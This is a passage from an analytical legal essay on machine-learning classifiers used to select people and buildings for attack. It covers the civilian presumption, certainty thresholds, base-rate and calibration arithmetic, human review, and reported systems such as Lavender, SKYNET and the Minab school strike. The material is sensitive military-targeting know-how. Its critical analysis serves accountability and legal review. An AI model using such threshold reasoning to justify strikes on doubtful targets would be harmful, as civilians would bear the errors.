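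*Judge AI* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether models respond to a change in the law. In an earlier experiment, 61 professional judges decided whether a case should be governed by Kansas law, which caps certain damages, or Nebraska law, which does not. The experimenters varied the applicable legal doctrine and how sympathetic the parties were, and neither detectably influenced the judges. When researchers gave language models the same task, the law mostly influenced their answers and sympathy did not. Choosing between two states' laws in a written case is much simpler than inferring a man's role from fragments of surveillance, but the method would work for a targeting guide.

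A developer could run a model twice on the same invented files, once with a guide that follows the ICRC's reading and once with one that follows the US Department of Defense's. The label for the ammunition driver should stay the same, and the label for the armed group's cook should probably change. If the cook gets the same label both times, the developer has reason to suspect that the model is using a definition of a fighter that didn't come from either guide.

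## Turning a score into a yes or no when the law presumes civilian status

Suppose a trained program gives the man who dug at the roadside a score of 0.8 for direct participation in hostilities (DPH). Somebody has to decide whether 0.8 is high enough to propose him as a target. The law has a rule for cases of doubt, but no treaty expresses it as a number.

### How much doubt protects a person

Under Article 50(1) of AP I, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". This wording covers doubt about whether someone is a civilian, but it does not mention doubt about what a known civilian is doing, such as whether he is laying a mine. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, which is an interpretation and not treaty text, extends the presumption to these cases, so an attacker who doubts whether a civilian's conduct amounts to DPH must presume that it does not. The extension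 matters for classifiers because sensors and records often leave a person's conduct in doubt.

Neither text specifies how much doubt is enough. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) traces the gap to the conference that drafted AP I. Australia proposed that the presumption should last until a person's status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that it should end once there were "reasonable grounds" to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected both amendments and left the question open. "Doubt" can hardly mean any doubt at all, since most attacks involve some doubt and states have never treated that as a complete bar to attack.

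Courts and military manuals have mostly answered by asking what a reasonable commander would do. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, in the circumstances and on the information available, that the person is a combatant. The ICRC also makes the required certainty depend on the situation, including the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. Schmitt and Schauss collect several other formulas, none of which contains a number:

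| Where it applies | Wording |
|---|---|
| British military manual | Only "substantial doubt" requires treating the person as a civilian |
| US rules of engagement in Iraq | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate |
| US policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields (2013) | "Near certainty", as a matter of policy, not law |
| Experts' manual on air and missile warfare | Doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back |

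Until July 2023, the US Department of Defense said in its manual that customary law did not presume civilian status. It argued that the certainty such a presumption demanded "would not account for the realities of war" (quoted in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*). Even then, the manual prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative" considerations.

Under the revised text, commanders must presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023) quotes a passage that applies this presumption to conduct too. If nothing indicates that a person is a combatant, commanders may attack only if the information, evaluated in good faith, indicates direct participation in hostilities (DPH). They may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and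 take feasible precautions to verify the target. The department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, stressed in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the law does not prevent commanders from making timely decisions. The revision therefore changes the commander's starting presumption more than the amount of evidence required.

The Department of Defense said in 2023 that it would keep updating the manual, but it appears not to have changed this rule since. However, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams meant to limit harm to civilians. This weakens a standard that relies on good faith and professional judgement.

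### Whether to state the required certainty as a percentage

Vestner argues that a force using AI will have to define the exact level of certainty that counts as the absence of doubt, and gives 80% as an example. The level could vary with the situation, the target and the expected civilian harm, but Vestner says it should never fall below 50%, because there would then be more uncertainty than certainty.

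The best argument for stating a figure is that a program which flags people above a certain score already has a threshold. If lawyers don't choose it, an engineer will, perhaps by picking a value that produces a manageable number of flags. A written figure also lets a reviewer compare operators, check later whether a force raised or lowered its standard, and estimate how many mistakes to expect. If a force attacks 1,000 people who each have exactly an 80% chance of being lawful targets, it should expect 200 of them not to be.

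Some military lawyers want more precision even without AI. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published in Articles of War, former US military legal adviser Brian Cox objects to telling a commander to presume civilian status in case of doubt without being able to state "what degree of certainty is required" to overcome the presumption. Cox was criticizing the 2023 revision, but his objection also supports giving the commander a clearer standard.

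Schmitt and Schauss oppose a fixed threshold because they think the acceptable uncertainty depends on what is at stake. The more valuable the target, the more uncertainty they would accept. They express this as an inequality:

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

Here V_DE is the value of the effect the attacker wants and P_DE is the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the value placed on the harm if the target turns out to be a civilian, and P_UH is the probability of that harm. A simple case shows what the inequality implies. Let p be the probability that the person is a lawful target. Assume that the weapon is equally likely to kill the person either way, and that killing a real target would certainly produce the desired effect. The condition then becomes:

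p > V_UH / (V_DE + V_UH)

If the commander values the effect and the harm equally, p must exceed 50%. If the commander values the effect three times as much as the harm, p need only exceed 25%, which would permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically and agree that speculation is never enough. A developer who turned the formula into code would be applying it mechanically, and the program would reverse the presumption of civilian status for a sufficiently valuable target.

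Other scholars would set a firmer minimum. Geoffrey Corn borrows graded standards of proof from American search law. For civilians who may be taking a direct part in hostilities, Corn would require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that participation is more likely than not. Adil Haque would require the evidence that a person may be attacked to clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and to be substantial enough to support a belief at all. Haque would also require more certainty when the suspected target has less military value. An attacker might need only a reasonable belief to strike an insurgent leader if waiting for better information was not feasible, but might need near-certainty to strike a minor administrator.

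Haque requires substantial evidence, but a percentage does not show how much evidence it is based on. A program may score one person at 0.8 from two old phone records and another at 0.8 from months of observation. It would be much more reasonable to suspend judgement about the first person.

A percentage may also make a commander less careful. A commander who sees "82%" beside a required 80% may think the legal question is settled. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilians will be less protected if states let probabilistic outputs replace legal assessment.

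On balance, a force should set a written numerical threshold but use it only to rule people out. The program should not propose anyone below the threshold to an operator as a target, and anyone above it should still be presumed a civilian until someone has assessed the evidence. This keeps the advantages of a written threshold without substituting it for the judgment of a reasonable commander. The threshold must also refer to the probability that the person is a lawful target, which a program's score seldom measures.

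### A stricter match or a longer list

Wolf gives an example of how changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. If a force flags only people who show every sign in a set, each person it flags will have a 99% probability of belonging to the target class, but it will miss half of the real targets. If it flags anyone who shows at least 90% of the signs, it will find more targets but also flag more civilians.

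Wolf gives no figures for the looser match, so the ones below are invented. They assume a population of 1,000,000 that includes 1,000 targets.

| | All signs required | At least 90% of signs required |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Civilians flagged | 5 | 200 |
| Precision | 99% | 80% |
| Recall | 50% | 80% |

The looser match adds 300 targets and 195 civilians, so 39% of the people it adds are civilians. Overall precision is still 80% because the list also includes the near-certain cases, so the list as a whole would meet an 80% minimum if the force had set one. But the presumption protects each person separately, so a reviewer should check how often the program is right about people who only just pass the threshold.

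Wolf treats the choice of threshold as a question of feasibility, in which the commander weighs civilians spared against targets missed. But Wolf accepts that a method must meet the minimum standards of distinction regardless of the military disadvantage, and that a method with an extremely high error rate may be indiscriminate if operators do not correct its errors. Wolf does not say what the minimum is.

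Wolf's "rate of false positives" for the full match, one in 100, is the share of flagged people who are civilians. In the invented population, the false-positive rate, meaning the share of all civilians who are flagged, is 5 out of 999,000, or 0.0005%. A reviewer who confused the two would expect the program to flag 9,990 civilians instead of 5.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A developer may correctly report a false-positive rate of 1%, and a reviewer may take this to mean that 99 out of 100 flagged people are targets. In a large population, the actual share can be far lower.

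### One million people

Suppose a force runs a classifier on 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 fit the label. All the numbers in this example are invented. The classifier finds 90% of the people who fit the label and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- It correctly flags 90% of 10,000, which is 9,000 people.
- It wrongly flags 1% of 990,000, which is 9,900 people.
- It flags 18,900 people in total, so precision is 9,000 / 18,900, or 47.6%.

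The class is rare, as the military trucks were in the larger set of photographs, so more than half of the flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 1%. The *base rate*, the share of the population that belongs to the class, is also 1% here.

A developer may not notice this in testing, because test sets are often balanced to include enough examples of a rare class. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 people who fit the label and 1,000 who do not. The same classifier correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 10, so its precision is 900 / 910, or 98.9%. That figure is correct for the test set, but a commander can learn very little from it about the population, where a much smaller share of people fit the label.

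A reviewer can use Bayes' rule to convert precision in the balanced test into precision in the population. The classifier is 90 times as likely to flag someone who fits the label as someone who does not (90% divided by 1%). Multiplying the odds that a person fits the label by 90 therefore gives the odds after a flag. In the balanced test, the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 90 to 1, or 98.9%. In the population, they start at 1 to 99 and become 90 to 99, or 47.6%. The reviewer therefore needs an estimate of the base rate where the force will use the system. If that estimate is uncertain, the developer should report precision as a range.

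So far, the example has assumed that everyone who fits the label is a lawful target. Now suppose the label means "member of the movement", and only 60% of its members are lawful targets under the force's reading of the law. The others might be teachers or clerks. Suppose also that the classifier detects both groups equally well and that no one outside the movement is a lawful target.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
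|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the label and is a lawful target | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Fits the label but is not a lawful target | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Does not fit the label | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 5,400 of the 18,900 people flagged are lawful targets, which is 28.6%. Testing against the original labels would still give 47.6%, because the 3,600 teachers and clerks would count as correct. A larger test set with the same labels would only make that estimate more precise. To find the error, somebody has to check a sample of the labels against the law.

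Better engineering cannot solve this problem either. If the developer eliminated all 9,900 flags on people outside the label, measured precision would be 100%, but 40% of the people flagged would still not be lawful targets.

### What the score is a probability of

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the person fits the label only if the program is *calibrated*, which means that its scores match the observed frequencies. If it is, about 80 of every 100 people who score 0.8 fit the label. Many programs rank people sensibly but give scores that are too high or too low as probabilities. Even a calibrated score gives only the chance that the person fits the label, which people often mistake for the chance that the person is a lawful target.

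To check calibration, a tester groups people with similar scores and counts how many in each group have the reference label. The people tested must resemble the population in which the force will use the program. If developers calibrate a program on data in which half the people fit the label, its scores will be far too high in a population where only 1% do, for the same reason that precision fell from 98.9% to 47.6%.

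Calibration can also get worse even if the program does not change. If half of the 10,000 people who fit the label leave the area and everyone else stays, the classifier will correctly flag 4,500 people and still wrongly flag 9,900. Its precision will fall from 47.6% to 31%. Operators might not notice, since each flag would look as convincing as before.

Scores that are right on average may still be wrong for particular groups. They may be too high for displaced families and too low for people who have never moved, with the errors cancelling out in the overall test. A tester should check calibration separately for groups of civilians who might share the signs the program uses.

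Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the probability that a person fits the label. In the example, 60% of the people who fit the label are lawful targets. If that share is the same at every score, someone with a calibrated score of 0.8 has a 48% chance of being a lawful target (0.8 × 0.6), and someone with a score of 1 has a 60% chance. A force that required 80% certainty could not reach that level with this program at any threshold, although the display might show hundreds of people with scores above 0.8.

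### What a person can add with the same file

Developers and armed forces often respond to such figures by pointing out that a person reviews each flag. How much this review helps depends on what the person can see. Wolf distinguishes a plausibility test, in which the operator looks at some of the program's data and judges whether the result seems right, from a check against information the program did not have.

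A plausibility test can catch some errors. An operator may notice that the file combines two people with the same name, or that a person who regularly visited a commander's house was a nurse making rounds. The operator may also apply a legal distinction that the label leaves out, if the file contains the necessary facts. But Wolf doubts that an operator could retrace the whole classification, because it involves so many signs and military operations leave little time.

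The remaining errors are hard for an operator to catch, because the program flagged these civilians for having records that resemble those of members, and the records will often look the same to a person. The operator may also count the evidence twice by treating a suspicious-looking file and a high score as independent opinions, although both rest on the same telephone records.

Suppose, again with invented rates, that an operator who sees only the program's file rejects 20% of the flags on people who are not lawful targets and 5% of the flags on people who are. Another operator has new information, such as recent observation of what each person is doing, and rejects 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

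| | Lawful targets still on the list | Others still on the list | Share who are lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | 5,400 | 13,500 | 28.6% |
| Check of the same file | 5,130 | 10,800 | 32.2% |
| Check with new information | 4,860 | 1,350 | 78.3% |

The check of the same file is worth doing because it removes 2,700 people who should not be on the list, but two thirds of those who remain are still not lawful targets. The check with new information does far better but still falls slightly short of Vestner's 80%. A requirement that "a human approves every target" does not specify the operator's *detection rate*, Wolf's term for the share of the program's false positives that the operator catches, so a reviewer should ask for that figure.

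Gathering new information has military drawbacks. Spending ten minutes on each of the 18,900 files would take 3,150 hours, and collecting fresh intelligence would take longer. A second check also rejects some real targets. But when more than 70% of the flags are wrong, a force would need a very strong military reason to skip a check that could remove most of the wrong ones.

The data may also be unreliable. In *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, published on *Articles of War*, the blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham ask whether commanders can be expected to know how to question data from commercial suppliers, and what happens if someone has tampered with it. An operator who sees only the altered file has little chance of noticing the change.

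Sari divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and establishing which person or object it is. Sari applies this division to autonomous weapons, but it also shows what a plausibility test leaves out. An operator who rereads the program's file gathers no new information, and can assess a record's reliability only if the file shows where the record came from.

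If the operator cannot get more information, the doubt remains. Arthur van Coller, a law professor at the University of Fort Hare, argues in *Redefining Doubt*, published in Articles of War, that manuals should tell forces to "treat" a doubtful person as a civilian, because forces can follow that instruction without having to believe anything about the person's status. The operator would then keep watching the man at the roadside, or send someone to look in the hole, before deciding whether he may be attacked.

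## What is known about systems that have classified people for attack

Armed forces seldom publish the labels, training data or error rates of the software they use to find targets. Outsiders know about these systems mostly from leaked documents, anonymous insiders and official denials. The best-documented program that classified people is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. The military acknowledges that its intelligence analysts use Lavender but rejects most of what insiders have said about it.

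### Lavender as insiders describe it

The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the program in *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war. They said Lavender used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The program was trained on data about known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Anyone who shared enough of their characteristics got a high rating and became a potential target. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

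According to the officers, the army needed such a program because it had changed its policy. In earlier wars it bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer had to build the case against each one manually. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to target every operative of Hamas's military wing in this way, whatever their rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it did not know who they were.

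The policy has some support in law. The ICRC's reading permits attacks on members of an armed group who have a continuous combat function, even when they are at home, and the American reading permits attacks on more of the group's members. But Hamas also governed Gaza, and the ICRC distinguishes a movement's armed forces from its other institutions. A label for the military wing therefore had to exclude people who worked for the Hamas government.

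One source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. According to the source, the team also used data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. The source worried most about how this data would affect the program. If civil defence workers are labelled as operatives, the program will flag people who communicate as they do, and many of those people will be civilians with no link to Hamas.

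This person is the only source for the claim about the training data. Other officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers by mistake, which fits the claim. They said it also flagged militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. These errors only partly confirm the claim, because police officers in a territory that Hamas governed would probably have had contact with its members, so a program trained only on fighters might have flagged them too.

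Lavender's features are not public, but the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggested some for a similar machine in a 2021 book. They included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war. If Lavender used features like these, the bombing would have made civilians look more like militants.

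A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the army also lowered the rating threshold for attack on days without enough targets. B. described this as a change in how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and said that at the broader settings the machine brought up civil defence personnel and police officers. A lower threshold reduces how closely a person must resemble the training examples without changing the label's meaning. In practice, however, the threshold determined whom the army treated as an operative, and the officers said that pressure for more targets led the army to lower it.

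### The 90% figure and the check for a male voice

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its sweeping use. Because the sample contained only people the program had selected, the 90% figure measures its precision, not how many militants it missed. The sample was large enough to estimate that precision, since with 300 people the margin of error would be between three and four percentage points.

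The more serious doubt is about what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham's article describes the other 10% as people outside the military wing, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. But the check reportedly tested for "affiliation with Hamas". If the checkers applied that term as loosely as the training team did, a civil defence worker would have counted as a correct identification, and the list would have included more than 3,700 protected people. The 90% figure may therefore not have measured the probability that a person was a lawful target, even though it is above the 80% certainty that Vestner gave as an example.

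It would also have missed some later mistakes. B. said most of Lavender's errors occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person. In Wolf's terms, this is an error of identification rather than classification. Comparing names with intelligence files could have shown that 90% of the names were correct, but it would not have shown who was carrying the phones. A sample drawn at one threshold also cannot show how accurate the program was after officers lowered the threshold.

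Once the army had approved the list, the officers said, their only check on whether a junior target was a militant was to make sure that the person was a man. The army believed that the military wings had no women, so a female voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and reported having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could catch some errors, but none that involved a civilian man.

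Another officer defended the practice by saying that a war leaves no time to investigate every target and that only senior commanders were worth a full investigation. Schmitt and Schauss, like Haque, take the opposite position. They would require more certainty for a less valuable target, so by their standards the junior militants needed the more careful check.

The label also affected people who were not on the list. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. A label cannot determine whether such deaths are proportionate, but if the person was wrongly marked, killing them would have brought no military advantage to weigh against the civilian deaths.

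The officers' accounts do not fully agree. One officer, E., said that the army stopped bombing junior militants in large numbers after two weeks at most, but the others said that the approval to rely on Lavender came at about the end of that period. Units may have worked differently, or the officers may have misremembered a chaotic month. The discrepancy affects estimates of how many people died because of the program, a number that nobody has established.

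### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told Abraham that no such kill list existed and that AI tools only help officers, who must examine each target themselves. The IDF's fuller account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated 19 October 2026), describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives of armed groups in Gaza. It states that analysts may not identify someone as a target solely because that person is in the database.

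The IDF describes a sequence of human decisions. A trained analyst identifies the target under a binding procedure, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander, who is not one of the intelligence officers, then decides whether to strike. Each strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm, and the rules forbid striking a whole category of people without such assessments. The IDF argues that its tools make mistakes less likely by giving the analyst more of the relevant intelligence.

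The procedure allows attacks on people identified as members of an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", and on people who directly participate in hostilities. This definition is narrower than the loose sense of "Hamas operative". It appears broader on membership than the Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment, which required the state to show direct participation. The IDF does not explain how an analyst decides that someone is a member.

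The two sides may disagree less about the software than about its use. A database that cross-references people can also rate them, and the IDF does not mention ratings, thresholds, training data or error rates in its statement. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre said of a similar system, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people make the decisions. That system was first used in 2021, so it may not have been Lavender. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel has compared Lavender itself to a glorified Excel sheet.

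The main dispute is therefore about what happened between the flag and the approval. A label that was too broad mostly wasted analysts' time if they independently tested every flag against the IDF's definition, but the label determined who was attacked if officers only listened for a male voice. Both accounts could be accurate, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they say they did. Accounts from six officers cannot show how every unit worked, and a written rule is weak evidence that people followed it during the heaviest bombing of the war. Logs of which files analysts opened, and for how long, could settle much of the question.

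### Reporting and legal criticism since 2024

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers (Abraham and Szor, 2026). One interviewee had helped to develop Lavender and admitted having been "uncomfortable" (The National, 2026). Officers in the film described a system that found targets with data from thousands of hacked phones. They said that the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough to trigger a strike (Balmer, 2026). This phrase could indicate where a man was, but not whether the law allowed an attack on him.

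The IDF rejected the film's allegations, objecting that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served in the military. In a later, longer rebuttal, it denied letting AI select targets or approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, according to Ben Kimon (2026), *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The film adds witnesses, but it is not fully independent confirmation of the 2024 account, because Abraham worked on both and the directors say they had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles.

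The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak argue that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of IHL. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they describe its method as positive-unlabeled learning. The program starts with a few confirmed militants and a very large number of people whose status is unknown, then scores everyone by their similarity to the confirmed militants. Such data contain no confirmed civilians, so a developer cannot directly measure how many civilians the program flags.

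Woodcock says that the score represents the probability of membership in, or "closeness to", a militant group, whereas Abraham describes it as concerning activity in the military wing. The difference matters because none of the three readings of the law allows an attack on someone for being close to a militant, as a doctor or a brother may be. If Woodcock is right, no threshold on the score could establish that someone was a lawful target. The argument depends on journalists' accounts of the system and is only as reliable as they are.

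Ben Daniel (2026) makes a more general criticism in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that attacks are examined one at a time under IHL, which reveals almost nothing once an army produces targets by the thousand. Lawyers do often work this way, but the law may not limit them to it. On Wolf's broad reading of the duty to verify, the choice of a method is itself a precaution, so a lawyer could ask whether it was lawful to adopt a list with a known error rate, without examining any particular strike.

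### The Gospel and its labels for buildings

Abraham contrasts Lavender with the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which marks buildings and structures instead of people. Rehak says less is known about the Gospel, but that it classifies buildings by use, from private homes and businesses to military sites. The IDF says it first used the Gospel operationally in 2021, and that the system suggests objects with a greater potential of "military affiliation". An analyst must then examine the reasons for each suggestion.

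Affiliation is not part of the legal test. An armed group may own buildings that contribute nothing to the fighting, and a building it has no ties to may contribute a great deal if fighters shoot from it. In its summary of the procedure, the IDF says that analysts apply the first half of the treaty test, an effective contribution to military action. The summary omits the second half, a definite military advantage from the attack, though the IDF does say that commanders assess the expected advantage before each strike. The label could therefore give analysts a lead, but it does not establish that the building was a military objective.

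The pace of the bombing raises doubts about how closely analysts could examine each target. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff said that the army had struck 1,500 targets but did not have 5,000 approved targets. By day 35, the army said it had struck 15,000, an average of about 430 a day. If both accounts are right, the army approved most of those targets during the war or struck them without approval. These figures don't prove that the reviews were inadequate, because a large enough staff could have examined every target properly. They also don't show how many of the targets came from the Gospel.

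### SKYNET and its seven examples

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a fairly narrow label but almost no examples of it. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published. It describes a program for finding couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The program used 80 features of call and movement records from about 55 million phones in Pakistan to look for phones whose owners behaved like known couriers.

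The NSA had seven known courier examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM identity. In the main test, it held back one pair at a time, trained a classifier on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, and checked whether the classifier could find the missing pair. The agency assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target. When it set the threshold so that the classifier missed half the couriers, the false-positive rate was 0.18%.

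To get more examples, the agency searched its intelligence reports for the word "courier". It kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns and added them to the training data. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008%. At that rate, the system would still wrongly flag about 4,400 of 55 million phones.

The figures are imprecise because there were so few known couriers. One more success or failure would change the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The extra examples were also proxy labels, since a phone number in a report that mentions a courier may not belong to a courier. Analysts had selected these numbers partly for their travel, so a program that measured travel would naturally find similarities among them. Another of the agency's own measures, the mean reciprocal rank, worsened from about 1/10 to 1/14. This measure is higher when known couriers appear nearer the top of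 the list.

The NSA was also encouraged that 21 of the 500 phones with the highest scores were already under surveillance, when a random selection would have included fewer than one. But this only shows that the program gave high scores to some people who were already suspected, and not all of them were suspected of being couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". The slides do not show what the other 479 people did.

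One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, as the probable user of the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received tapes from him, so his work could easily explain why his travel and calls resembled a courier's. The program was not the only source of suspicion. The Intercept points out that Zaidan already had a watch-list number, which suggests that the government had an earlier file on him. The slides contain no evidence that he was a member of al-Qaeda.

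"Courier" is not a legal category. Under the ICRC's interpretation, a courier probably takes a direct part in hostilities when carrying the order for a particular attack, but probably not when carrying a leader's letters or recordings. The American interpretation might treat a regular courier as a functional member of the group. This difference hardly matters for surveillance, because tracking any kind of courier can reveal where a leader is, which is how the CIA found bin Laden. The label would be much less suitable for choosing whom to attack.

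Nobody outside the government has established whether SKYNET was used in that way. The slides do not mention strikes, and the NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results. Critics point to a 2014 remark by the agency's former director Michael Hayden, "we kill people based on metadata", which shows that metadata contributed to strikes, but not that these scores did. An Ars Technica article, reposted by Gorilla Radio Blog as *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), called Zaidan the program's highest-rated target, although the slide ranks him first only among phones with a particular travel pattern. American courts have not clarified the matter. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* recounts that when Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker, sued over his alleged place on a kill list, the government invoked state secrets and the judge dismissed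 the case. The NSA did not tell SPYSCAPE whether it still used the program.

### Signature strikes

American forces had been inferring people's status from their behaviour without a trained classifier. In signature strikes, they attacked people because their conduct fitted a profile, often without knowing their names. Whether such a strike is lawful depends on what behaviour the profile requires. People firing mortars at a base may be attacked for that behaviour itself. A profile that requires only that armed men travel together uses their behaviour as a proxy for status, and it is a poor proxy wherever herdsmen and villagers also carry guns.

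These strikes show that the problem is older than machine learning. Software can apply a profile to millions of people, while a human analyst can at least explain which behaviour seemed suspicious. Both kinds of targeting can produce misleading records. The Intercept notes that American drone strikes killed many hundreds of civilians and unidentified people described as "militants", some of whom may have attracted attention through their phone patterns. Such descriptions would be no more reliable as training labels than the names on earlier target lists.

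### Project Maven and the school in Minab

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, started with simpler labels. Its software learned to detect objects such as vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. An annotator can usually choose the right label by looking at the video, and the legal decision comes later. Maven has since become the Maven Smart System, a much broader intelligence platform supplied by the American company Palantir. Other errors in the data can still mislead its users even when the object labels are reliable.

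On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts, and too much reliance on AI.

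American intelligence had classified the site of the Iranian primary school as a military facility years before the attack. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 American analysts noticed that the site's use had changed, but they recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details come from American press reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Some staff at US Central Command had reportedly expected Palantir's Maven system to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

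The old entry may well have been correct when somebody made it, but the law requires a target to be a military objective at the time of the attack. Article 52(3) of AP I also requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian if there is doubt about its use. That presumption helps only if the attacker has doubts, and an old entry marked "military" can prevent them. The force needed a record of when somebody had last checked the site and a way to get the 2019 observation to the people choosing targets, rather than a sharper legal definition of a military facility.

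The public evidence does not yet show whether the Maven software proposed the school as a target or displayed an entry that people had already selected. In July, American lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its review of the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, Erfan still described the review as unreleased.

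### Four types of failure

The cases point to four types of failure. The public evidence about the Gospel is too thin to place it in the table.

| Type of failure | Case | Reported problem | What remains in dispute or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition too broad | Lavender | Civil defence workers among the examples of operatives | What the label covered; the IDF denies that Lavender is a list of approved targets |
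| Too few examples | SKYNET | Seven known couriers | Whether the scores contributed to any strike |
| Record out of date | Minab | A school still listed as a military site | What part Maven played, and who should have caught the error |
| Output read as a legal finding | Lavender | Officers approved flags after checking for a male voice | How often this happened; the IDF says an analyst must examine every target |

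Signature strikes belong with the last type when the profile consists of proxies, although people, not software, made the match. SKYNET would also belong there if anyone had ordered a strike because of a high score.

Fixing one failure can cause another or leave it in place. The NSA had too few examples, so it accepted phone numbers from any report that mentioned a courier, which made its label looser. More training data would not have helped Lavender if the extra examples had included more rescue workers. A careful analyst who reads the file before approving a target can reject one that was flagged because of a loose definition, but may still approve an attack on a school if the file lists it as a barracks.

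## What a weapons review under Article 36 can detect

Suppose a ministry of defence wants to buy a program that ranks people as possible members of an armed group. The ministry's lawyers count only the group's fighters as members, but annotators following the supplier's guide label anyone the group pays a "member", so the training data includes clerks and teachers under that label. A lawyer who compared the guide with the ministry's legal opinion would quickly spot the mismatch. Article 36 of AP I obliges states to review new weapons before using them, but the reviewer will read that guide only if several conditions are met.

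### Whether there is a duty to review

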